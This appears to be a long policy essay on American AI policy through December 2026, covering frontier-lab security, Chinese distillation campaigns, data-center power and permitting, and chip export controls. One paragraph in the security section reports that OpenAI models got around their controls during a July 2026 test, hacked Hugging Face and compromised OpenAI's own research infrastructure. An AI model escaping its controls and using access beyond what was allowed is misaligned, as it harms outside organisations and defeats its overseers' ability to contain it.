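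A lab at SL1 can keep out amateurs, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. At SL3 it can withstand cybercrime syndicates or a disloyal employee. SL5 is for a lab that a foreign state has made a priority target. Its requirements include keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, routinely inspecting devices and disabling most communication at the hardware level. A former hacker for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, told Harris and Harris that reaching SL5 would be "really hard".

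Nevo was thinking mainly of future systems, and told VentureBeat when discussing the report that it was plausible models would matter greatly to national security within two years. That forecast has held up well. In June 2026 Trump ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to help develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

The labs' security levels are not public, according to the FAR.AI speaker, who said that some researchers still kept model weights on their laptops, although labs were increasingly confining the weights to data centers. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable weights undetected. By his account, managers knew about the flaws for months without fixing them. Several researchers said in early 2025 that security had improved over the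 previous year but still could not stop a foreign state.

An accident in July 2026 exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's defenses. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen 2026) recounts that OpenAI models got around their controls during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Skilled foreign hackers might have been able to exploit the same weaknesses, although the models had the advantage of starting inside the company.

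RAND later extended its framework to training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 kinds of attack and define five more security levels. They mainly advise dividing up knowledge so that few people see a complete insight. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary corporate security, and the third adds formal secrecy classifications and checks on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. They leave each organization to decide which of its insights justify such measures.

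### Gladstone AI's claim that every lab is penetrated

Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote their April 2025 report for the company Gladstone AI after a year of research. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, data-center builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a data center with former special forces operators. One of the operators thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable the $2 billion facility, and its head of security said repairs would take at least six months.

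Their best-known claim is that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). It rests largely on the judgment of one unnamed former defense official with experience in counterintelligence. Other anonymous sources offer some support. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said legislators would want to shut things down if they knew how compromised one lab might be. A researcher repeated a joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did.

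Harris and Harris also cite public cases. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and other Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' cloud data. These cases show that China tries to steal from American technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has spies in every frontier lab. "Penetrated" is also vague. It could mean anything from having one poorly placed informant to regularly copying the model weights.

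Harris and Harris redacted many details and offered to brief officials in person, so outsiders cannot check much of their evidence. They recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have. This assumption is prudent for designing defenses, but it isn't evidence that the thefts took place.

More recent figures are inconclusive. In June 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers linked to China were behind more than 58% of targeted, state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the figure does not measure how many succeeded.

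Chinese AI companies have gone to great lengths to distill American models. This counts somewhat against the most alarming reading, because they would have less reason to do it if Chinese intelligence regularly gave them the weights. But the spies may keep what they steal, or share only training methods. China has very likely taken something valuable from at least one frontier lab. The claim about all of them is a plausible opinion from people who may know more than they can say.

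### What the state could do for the labs

Hammond's security audits and Fist's loans with security conditions were early proposals of this kind. Harris and Harris wanted the government to brief the labs regularly about foreign threats, and the NSA to work directly with every lab on its defenses.

Trump adopted a voluntary version of several of these ideas in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies could share intelligence, help vet staff, stage mock attacks, strengthen data centers and join in security research that companies could not do alone.

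| Measure | Who pays | Is it voluntary for labs? | Cost in openness and foreign talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share intelligence | Mostly the government | Yes | Small |
| Vet staff | The government for its checks, the labs for delays and lost recruits | Yes under the 2026 memorandum, but not in a government-run AGI project | Large, especially for researchers with family in China |
| Build secure facilities | Unsettled; most proposals combine private money with public loans or subsidies | Yes, unless it is a condition of a loan or contract | Large at the highest security levels |
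| Set standards | The government writes them and the labs pay to meet them | Usually | Small at the lower levels, large at the top |
| Act against distillation | The labs pay for detection, and cloud companies would pay to screen customers | Yes for the labs, but sanctions would bind the companies that deal with Chinese firms | Moderate, since honest users may lose features |

Vetting is the most contentious of these. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at frontier labs are foreign-born, and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees are Chinese nationals. Former officials told them that China pressures people through relatives and property on the mainland, and also targets some American citizens of Chinese origin. Harris and Harris wanted investigators to check employees' families and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their phones.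 They also proposed an executive order that would let labs dismiss people who failed the vetting without facing wrongful termination lawsuits.

They conceded that such vetting would slow research and run into constitutional obstacles, and that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology. The policy could also backfire, because a researcher whom an American lab rejects can take the same knowledge to a Chinese one. Vetting would also burden many innocent Chinese Americans only because of where their relatives live.

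In its 2025 filing on the Action Plan, the Foundation for American Innovation asked the State Department to create an "AI Talent Network" with friendly countries to attract more foreign researchers to the United States. A government can recruit widely and still vet carefully, but slow or intrusive checks will deter some recruits. Harris and Harris proposed a faster clearance process and wider use of a program that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners. Checking people individually is at least more precise than excluding them by nationality, as a government order did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two AI models.

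Secure buildings raise a similar problem. Harris and Harris recommended remote sites because spies can easily hide listening equipment in a crowded city. They thought many of the best researchers consider the work a calling and so would put up with isolation and surveillance. That may be true of some, but a lab will have to pay for the buildings before it finds out whether its own researchers will accept those conditions.

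Harris and Harris also argued that spending on AI infrastructure would not be wasted even if superintelligence turned out to be decades away, because customers would still want the computing power. This is a good argument for chips and power plants, but a weaker one for isolated networks and hardened buildings, which few ordinary customers would pay for.

### Distillation

The evidence for distillation is much better than the evidence for stolen weights, because the labs can see the accounts involved. The Next Web reported that in early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an online journal of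 security law.

In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data acquired through distillation.

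The agencies used indirect evidence, the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, to infer how much the companies depended on distillation. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain some of the discrepancy.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, worries that China will use distillation to stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, then leap ahead when American investment falters (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). His argument doesn't depend on AGI. A government that expected the first AGI to be decisive would be foolish to plan on reaching it a year late. An American lab can interrupt distillation, which requires continued access to its model,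 but it can't take back stolen weights.

The federal agencies recommended that labs watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. But a customer whom a lab wrongly suspects could get worse answers without knowing it.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that companies hold back from sharing information because they are unsure what antitrust law lets them tell competitors. In 2014, federal officials addressed a similar worry by stating that antitrust law should not stand in the way of sharing cybersecurity information. Similar guidance on distillation would cost the government very little and remove an obstacle it created, so even a strict libertarian could support it.

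Sanctions would be more intrusive. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would have the government publish a list of companies that carry out these campaigns. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to, which would leave room to bargain. American cloud companies would have to screen their customers more carefully, and firms that had built products on freely available Chinese models could face legal trouble.

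Both the bill and the administration's April promise to hold foreign companies accountable left much to the president's discretion. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the administration's plan would frighten the Chinese labs, and so far he looks right. By June a federal panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

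American labs are awkward victims in this dispute because, as Johnson pointed out, artists, authors and media companies are suing them for training on their work without permission. FAI wanted the government to defend that kind of training. A conservative can consistently side with the labs in both disputes by objecting to the false accounts and broken contracts, but less easily by arguing that nobody may train a model on someone else's work without consent.

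### Who should pay for security

The case for public help is that companies cannot on their own defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. They don't have the government's classified information about threats, and they cannot impose sanctions, prosecute spies or retaliate. A theft could also harm the country far more than it harms the lab, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, even if it is very rich.

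The objection to free government help is that the labs have neglected precautions they could easily afford. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company understood the threat from Chinese spies but expected only a light penalty for poor security, whereas it would lose everything if it fell behind in the race to AGI. He admitted that he had no direct knowledge of its thinking. If he is right, free help would reward the neglect, and it would work better to require stronger security or make the labs liable for losses.

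Labs and the government could reasonably divide the cost according to RAND's security levels. Labs can pay for the lower levels, which consist mostly of measures any company with valuable secrets should take. Government help is easier to justify at the top levels, where the attacker is a foreign state and some of the necessary knowledge is classified.

Help at that level would probably bring some government control. Fist's loan conditions would impose it openly, with the advantage that companies give something in return. The June memorandum goes further with companies that supply AI to the military and intelligence agencies. Trump directed officials to ensure that no supplier can shut off or degrade a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without approval. Agencies are supposed to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though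 they can make exceptions for up to a year.

These conditions come with government contracts, so a lab could in principle accept security help without selling to the government. But it might find it hard to refuse the agencies vetting its staff and guarding its data centers. Conservatives who want the help without the control could ask Congress to write separate rules for security assistance that limit what officials may demand in return.

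### What the government had adopted by December 2026

Nearly all the measures in force by December were voluntary for the labs. In April, a memo from Kratsios, the president's science adviser, committed the administration to sharing information about distillation and helping companies develop defenses, but it was a policy statement, not a binding rule. The State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about the Chinese campaigns. On June 2, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump made protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries part of federal AI policy. The memorandum on security partnerships followed later that week, with a deadline in early October for setting them up. The agencies' September advisory gave every lab some of the government's intelligence.

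Congress had done less. In October Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation. In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation.

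The labs' own defenses may have had more effect. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation with its models, which makes it harder to extract the models' reasoning. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source expected further delay from new American limits on Chinese access to overseas computing power. Z.AI did release a smaller model in November, which the company says performs as well as models about three times its size.

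## Federal support for data centers and energy

Protecting American models from theft would achieve little if American labs couldn't keep building better ones. Besides chips, the labs need electricity and data centers, and conservatives who expect AGI soon worry that the country is slow to provide them.

### Electricity as the limit

Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is about as much as 55 large nuclear reactors would produce running nonstop for a year. In April 2026, the IEA expected data centers' annual use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3% of world demand. By November it projected 1,000 terawatt-hours, and it listed slow grid connections and scarce power equipment among the limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's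 *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Data centers' electricity demand is growing fast and is concentrated in a few places, which makes it harder to meet than a three percent share of world demand suggests. The White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity* (2026) cites an Energy Department estimate that American demand will rise by about 100 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers accounting for half the increase. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. At the end of 2024, developers were waiting to connect more than 2,000 gigawatts of new power plants to the grid, but historically they have completed only 14% of the capacity in such queues.

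Trump has exaggerated AI's energy needs. In January 2026 he said that AI would need more than double the energy the country currently has (Fortune, 2026). His own Energy Department estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use at most 12% by 2028 (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

Hammond made a more careful argument in an April 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Tariff chaos risks derailing the AI race America can't afford to lose* (2025). He thought advanced chips were America's only structural advantage over China in AI, and that energy would hold the country back in the longer run. He said China had added 446 gigawatts of generating capacity the year before, while the United States had added no net capacity. This understates American growth, since companies added several times as much capacity in 2024 as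 they retired, though much of it was solar panels and batteries, which can't supply power around the clock.

Hammond's forecast makes delay look especially harmful. He expected AI to be so powerful within four years that the trade mistakes of 2025 would seem trivial. But very large electricity users typically wait at least five years for a grid connection, according to the American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. A company that applied on the day of his interview would typically wait until at least 2030 for power, after the period he considered decisive.

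### Faster permits and federal land

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's effects and hear from the public before they approve it. Developers complain that the studies take years and that opponents can then challenge them in court. The government can exempt minor projects, set deadlines for the studies or make lawsuits harder.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, sets tighter deadlines for reviews and permits. It also cuts the time for suing over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote the bill. The administration says the law will lead to $1.5 trillion of new energy investment. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports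 that Trump and the Democrats who helped pass it disagree about whether that money should go to renewable energy.

The new federal permitting law will probably help data centers mainly by speeding up the power lines they depend on. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) explain in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that most data centers stand on private land and need permission from state and local officials, not federal ones. A federal change made over the summer may matter sooner to companies that generate their own power. The Environmental Protection Agency said that gas plants serving a data center without a connection to the grid were exempt from certain limits on pollutants that cause acid rain.

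The government is the landlord of federal land as well as its regulator, so it can lease a site to a company that pays for the data center. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. This costs taxpayers little if the company pays a market rent, though the site still needs a power supply. The idea is contentious in the West. Two Oregon Democrats, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, held up the permitting bill for a night in November during an effort to keep data centers off public land, according to *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026), which was published by a conservation group that opposed the bill.

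### Grid connections and emergency orders

Before a data center can draw power from the grid, engineers must check whether existing lines and plants can supply it, and someone must pay for any upgrades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, while states control retail sales and decide where plants are built. FERC had traditionally standardized connections for power plants and left customer connections to the states.

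In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to ask FERC to consider grid connections for users above 20 megawatts. A national rule would have taken two to five years. FERC instead sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators on June 18, 2026. Each had 60 days to justify or change its terms for large users, and 30 days to report how it would find enough power. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, thought this approach would hold up better in court because FERC said it would leave retail prices and plant sites to the states.

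The operators responded with different plans. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, proposed studying new data centers and power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). If FERC accepts the plan and PJM meets its own deadline, companies will get an answer much sooner, but they may still have to wait for the lines and plants to be built.

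In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, the agency objected that the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory. FERC was thus pushing grid operators to connect data centers faster while limiting what the operators could demand in return.

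Emergency orders bring power sooner than any of these reforms, because they apply to plants that already exist. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a plant to keep running when the grid faces a shortage. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. In May 2025, days before the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it, Wright ordered the plant to stay open, and he renewed the order repeatedly.

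Owners plan to retire 74 coal plants, with a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts, by the end of 2029, according to IFP. That is more than two-thirds of the growth in electricity demand that the Energy Department expects from data centers by 2030, which explains the appeal of keeping the plants open. But IFP warned that they pollute heavily and could not power the whole AI build-out. Ordering plants to stay open is also hard to reconcile with free markets. An owner that closes a plant has usually decided that it costs more than it earns. The government overrules that decision and leaves electricity customers to cover the losses.

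### Loans, purchase commitments and equity stakes

Faster permits do not increase the supply of equipment. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Small reactors and advanced geothermal plants might fill some of the gap, but Fist noted that their uncertain costs deter investors. The government can take on part of that risk in three ways.

Taxpayers lose money on a loan or loan guarantee only if the borrower fails to repay. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation, a large power company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. A free-market critic could reasonably ask why a profitable company with such a rich customer needed a public loan.

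A purchase commitment is a promise to buy power at a set price once a plant is running, which the developer can show to a bank when seeking a loan. If the market price falls below the set price, the buyer loses the difference. Private companies can make these commitments too. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have signed major nuclear deals, according to The National Interest (2026), and this weakens the case for federal commitments to established technologies.

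The government can also ask for a share of the profits. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, reported that Westinghouse is to build at least $80 billion of new reactors with government backing to power AI data centers. Cameco, one of Westinghouse's owners, announced in October 2025 that once the government committed to the reactors, it would receive a fifth of any cash Westinghouse paid out above $17.5 billion. Taxpayers would gain if the company did well, but federal officials also license reactors, so Westinghouse's competitors have reason to fear favoritism.

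| Tool | Kind of action | Who bears the cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Faster environmental review | Removes an obstacle | People who would have used the reviews or lawsuits to object |
| Federal land | Provides a public resource | Taxpayers, if the rent is too low |
| Grid-connection rules | Remove an obstacle by directing grid operators | Data centers or other customers, depending on how regulators divide the bill |
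| Emergency orders | Direct plant owners | Electricity customers |
| Loans | Put public money at risk | Taxpayers, if the borrower defaults |
| Purchase commitments | Put public money at risk | Taxpayers, if the market price falls |
| Equity stakes | Put public money at risk and give the government a stake | Taxpayers, and competitors if officials play favorites |

A conservative who expects AGI within five years has the most reason to favor the policies that work fastest, which mainly support coal and gas. Funding new reactors makes more sense for someone who expects a longer race or thinks the country will need enormous amounts of power to run AGI after it arrives.

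### Hammond's 200 reactors

In the same April 2025 interview, Hammond proposed spending $600 billion of tariff revenue on 200 small nuclear reactors built to one standard design. That comes to $3 billion each. The summary doesn't give their size, but if each produced 300 megawatts, like GE Vernova Hitachi's small reactor, together they would supply 60 gigawatts, more than the growth in data-center demand expected by 2030.

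Later deals suggest that $3 billion is optimistic for the first units. In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced a $40 billion partnership with Japan to build 3 gigawatts of GE Vernova Hitachi's reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, according to the Department of Energy. That is ten reactors at $4 billion each. At that price, Hammond's 200 reactors would cost $800 billion. If only the first ten cost that much, the other 190 would have to average about $2.9 billion to stay within his budget. Builders might achieve that by repeating one design, which is the main reason to standardize.

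Large reactors look cheaper. The $80 billion Westinghouse deal would pay for about eight reactors of just over a gigawatt each. At that price, $600 billion would buy 60 reactors, which would produce slightly more power than Hammond's 200. All of these figures come from announcements, and nuclear projects often go far over budget.

Hammond's funding source was also uncertain. Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, had predicted that tariffs would raise about $600 billion a year, but customs duties brought in less than $200 billion in fiscal year 2025. Hammond's plan would have used about three years of revenue at that level.

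A free-market conservative would probably object first to the tariffs, which are taxes that American buyers largely pay, and then to the single design, because if officials chose a poor one, the country would have 200 copies of it. The critic would also want the government to fix its own rules before spending anything, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has historically taken four to five years to approve a reactor. Hammond partly agreed. He wanted the Justice Department to settle a lawsuit in which Texas and Utah argued that the commission has no authority over small reactors, so that states could license them instead.

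Even with easier licensing, he thought nuclear power would not be profitable without a substantial government backstop. Free-market economists would normally see that as a reason not to build it. The best counterargument is that competitors learn from the first builders for free, so private companies will build too few of the first reactors. But this justifies helping with the first few reactors, not buying all 200. If the government promised to cover any cost above $3 billion for each of the first ten, and each cost $4 billion, taxpayers would pay $10 billion, a sixtieth of what Hammond proposed.

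Hammond's reactors could also do little to help the United States reach AGI first if FAI's timeline is right. FAI's filing on the Action Plan cited a forecast of strong AGI in 2030, but the Energy Department expects the small-reactor projects it is funding to produce power in the early 2030s.

### Results by December 2026

Private companies are paying for most of the construction. Meta is building a $50 billion data center in Louisiana, where Amazon announced $18 billion of projects in Shreveport. Meta was also still building its Prometheus campus in Ohio in November.

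At least 106 data centers, representing about $198 billion of planned investment, were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Liu and colleagues. The total includes projects that may only open late, so it doesn't show how much computing power the country has lost.

Federal support has contributed little to what companies have built so far. As of December 5, the permitting law was two days old, and the grid operators had filed their new connection plans less than three weeks earlier. Wright's emergency orders had an immediate effect, but they kept old plants open rather than adding new ones.

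Nuclear power has moved more slowly than Trump promised. In January he said the government would approve nuclear projects within three weeks. In March the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave TerraPower a construction permit for its Natrium reactor about two years after the company applied, which was quick by the commission's standards. In May the Energy Department awarded eight companies a combined $94 million to strengthen the nuclear industry. That is about 3% of what Hammond budgeted for one reactor.

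### The conservative backlash

Trump's support for data centers has divided his party. In an October 2026 poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Hallas (2026) reported in *'Sea change' in data center sentiment poses test for developers* that a conservative group planned protests across the country in July. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for energy, represents a district where residents are fighting over data centers.

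On August 31, Trump wrote that people would refuse a data center only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". *Republicans struggle for footing on data center response ahead of midterms* (Davidson and Brugger, 2026) reports that Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Republican in a competitive Pennsylvania district, answered that "my communities know what they want to live next to".

Republican leaders in the House defended data centers more tactfully. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said each community could choose. He told reporters that tax revenue from Meta's project had paid for a $50,000 bonus for every teacher in one Louisiana parish, and that data centers had helped cut property taxes by 30% in Loudoun County, Virginia. He also said studies prove that data centers don't add to the cost of the grid and are "paying their own way" (Portuondo and Brugger, 2026, *Pressure grows on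 House GOP leaders to act on data centers*).

The local benefits may be real, but the claim about the grid is doubtful. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped write the permitting law, estimated that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. If that is right, other customers would have paid much of the difference under the old policy. Heinrich had reason to favor a high estimate, though his office took the figure from a power consultancy.

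The White House has promoted a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. Many Republicans wanted something firmer. According to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), the House voted 417 to 3 in September for the Ratepayer Protection Act, but the bill only required state regulators to consider making data centers pay. Senator Heinrich blocked it as too weak, and the Senate failed to advance it on September 30.

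The permitting law is stricter. Data centers must pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, and utilities must get financial guarantees before building anything for them. A company may still owe its share after it stops buying power, so other customers are less likely to have to cover that cost if demand for AI collapses. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that FERC has 90 days to propose the detailed rules.

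This restricts AI companies, but it fits free-market principles fairly well, since customers normally pay for what they use. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) accepted the principle for any user above 100 megawatts and objected only to singling out data centers. The cost is also unlikely to stop the build-out. Heinrich estimates that the whole industry would pay an average of $5.5 billion a year, about a ninth of the price of Meta's Louisiana project.

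Paying for power lines may not be enough to protect household bills, because the wholesale price of electricity can rise for everyone when data centers compete for a limited supply. Regulators would struggle to determine how much of the increase any one data center caused. In January 2026 the administration and a bipartisan group of governors tried to address this by agreeing to direct PJM to hold an emergency auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants.

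Disputes over land and local control are harder to settle with money. In November, voters approved more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 outright bans. Some Republicans in Washington share their constituents' doubts. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republican senators to vote against the permitting bill. The law reduces some state powers, including those to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate power lines. Republicans who tell communities they can decide whether to accept data centers will find those provisions awkward to defend.

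Expecting AGI makes this conflict worse, because someone who thinks a few years could decide the race with China will be tempted to override a county's refusal. It also suggests a less coercive answer, since a company that believes it is close to AGI should be willing to pay a great deal for a site it can use quickly. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to offer more visible benefits, such as paved roads, a new school or improvements to a local hospital. Communities could still refuse, and the company would have to look elsewhere.

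## Chip export controls and the split on the right

New power plants and data centers won't keep American labs ahead if Chinese labs can buy the same chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump's allies disagree about whether to tighten or loosen the restrictions, and his administration has done both.

### How a chip control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, deciding which products need a license, for which countries and which uses. Officials may judge applications case by case or start from a presumption of denial.

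BIS sorts AI chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a chip to China requires a license if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips also need a license if they fit enough performance into a small area.

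Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of them. BIS therefore also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Under this "foreign direct product rule", a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can need permission from Washington.

Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. Smugglers buy servers through a company in a third country and ship them to China. Nvidia can legally sell China chips that score just below the threshold. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data center and use them over the internet.

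### From the first controls to the H200, 2022–2025

The Biden administration's first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which were otherwise much the same as its best chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023, BIS stopped using connection speed as a test, and Nvidia designed the H20, whose processing performance score of just under 2,400 fell below the new limits. The H20 is poor at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. This ability became more valuable once models began to reason at length before answering.

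In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest controls, describes it as a worldwide, tiered licensing system that also covered some model weights. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The decision deregulated sales to most countries but left the controls on China in place.

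In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened chip export controls by requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20, as the Foundation for American Innovation had asked in its filing on the AI Action Plan. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration reversed itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, but withhold the three best kinds.

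In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for a license application. The payment also made little sense as security policy. If the H20 would help the Chinese military, paying the Treasury would not change that, and if the chip was harmless, the government had no security reason to interfere with the sale.

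Trump went further in December 2025, when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 scores about the same as the H100 and more than six times as high as the H20. It was only one generation behind Nvidia's best chip. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The government arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

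Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had wanted tighter controls. His GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defense bill, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, as Faisal recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

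### The case for denying China chips

The case for export controls is, in short, Hammond's remark that advanced chips are America's only structural advantage over China in AI. China trains plenty of engineers and can copy published research, but it cannot yet make enough advanced chips.

Chip export controls matter far more to someone who expects AGI soon. A country with more computing power can train a better model and run more copies of it. Once models can do AI research, the country with more chips can therefore run more AI researchers. If those researchers improve the next model, an early lead in chips may grow by itself. On this view, an irreversible sale of chips to China in 2026 could help decide which country reaches AGI first.

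Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that China could become a $50 billion market for AI chips. Someone who thinks AGI will settle the balance of power between the United States and China would give up those sales without much hesitation. The loss is smaller when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because American companies will buy whatever China does not. The GAIN AI Act rested on that reasoning.

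China hawks in Congress support the same policy without necessarily expecting AGI. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened a hearing on December 3, 2026 by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". He also praised the free market for lifting up communities, then said that a company whose technology has profound security implications must comply (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed with him about China and called at the same hearing for reining in AI development at home. Chips can help design weapons and run surveillance systems long before anyone builds AGI, so the coalition for controls is much wider than the group that shares Hammond's forecast. His forecast mostly affects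 how much a person would sacrifice for the controls.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, argued throughout 2025 that America would win if most of the world's AI ran on American chips and lose if it ran on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Jensen Huang similarly told the committee in written testimony that the nation is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

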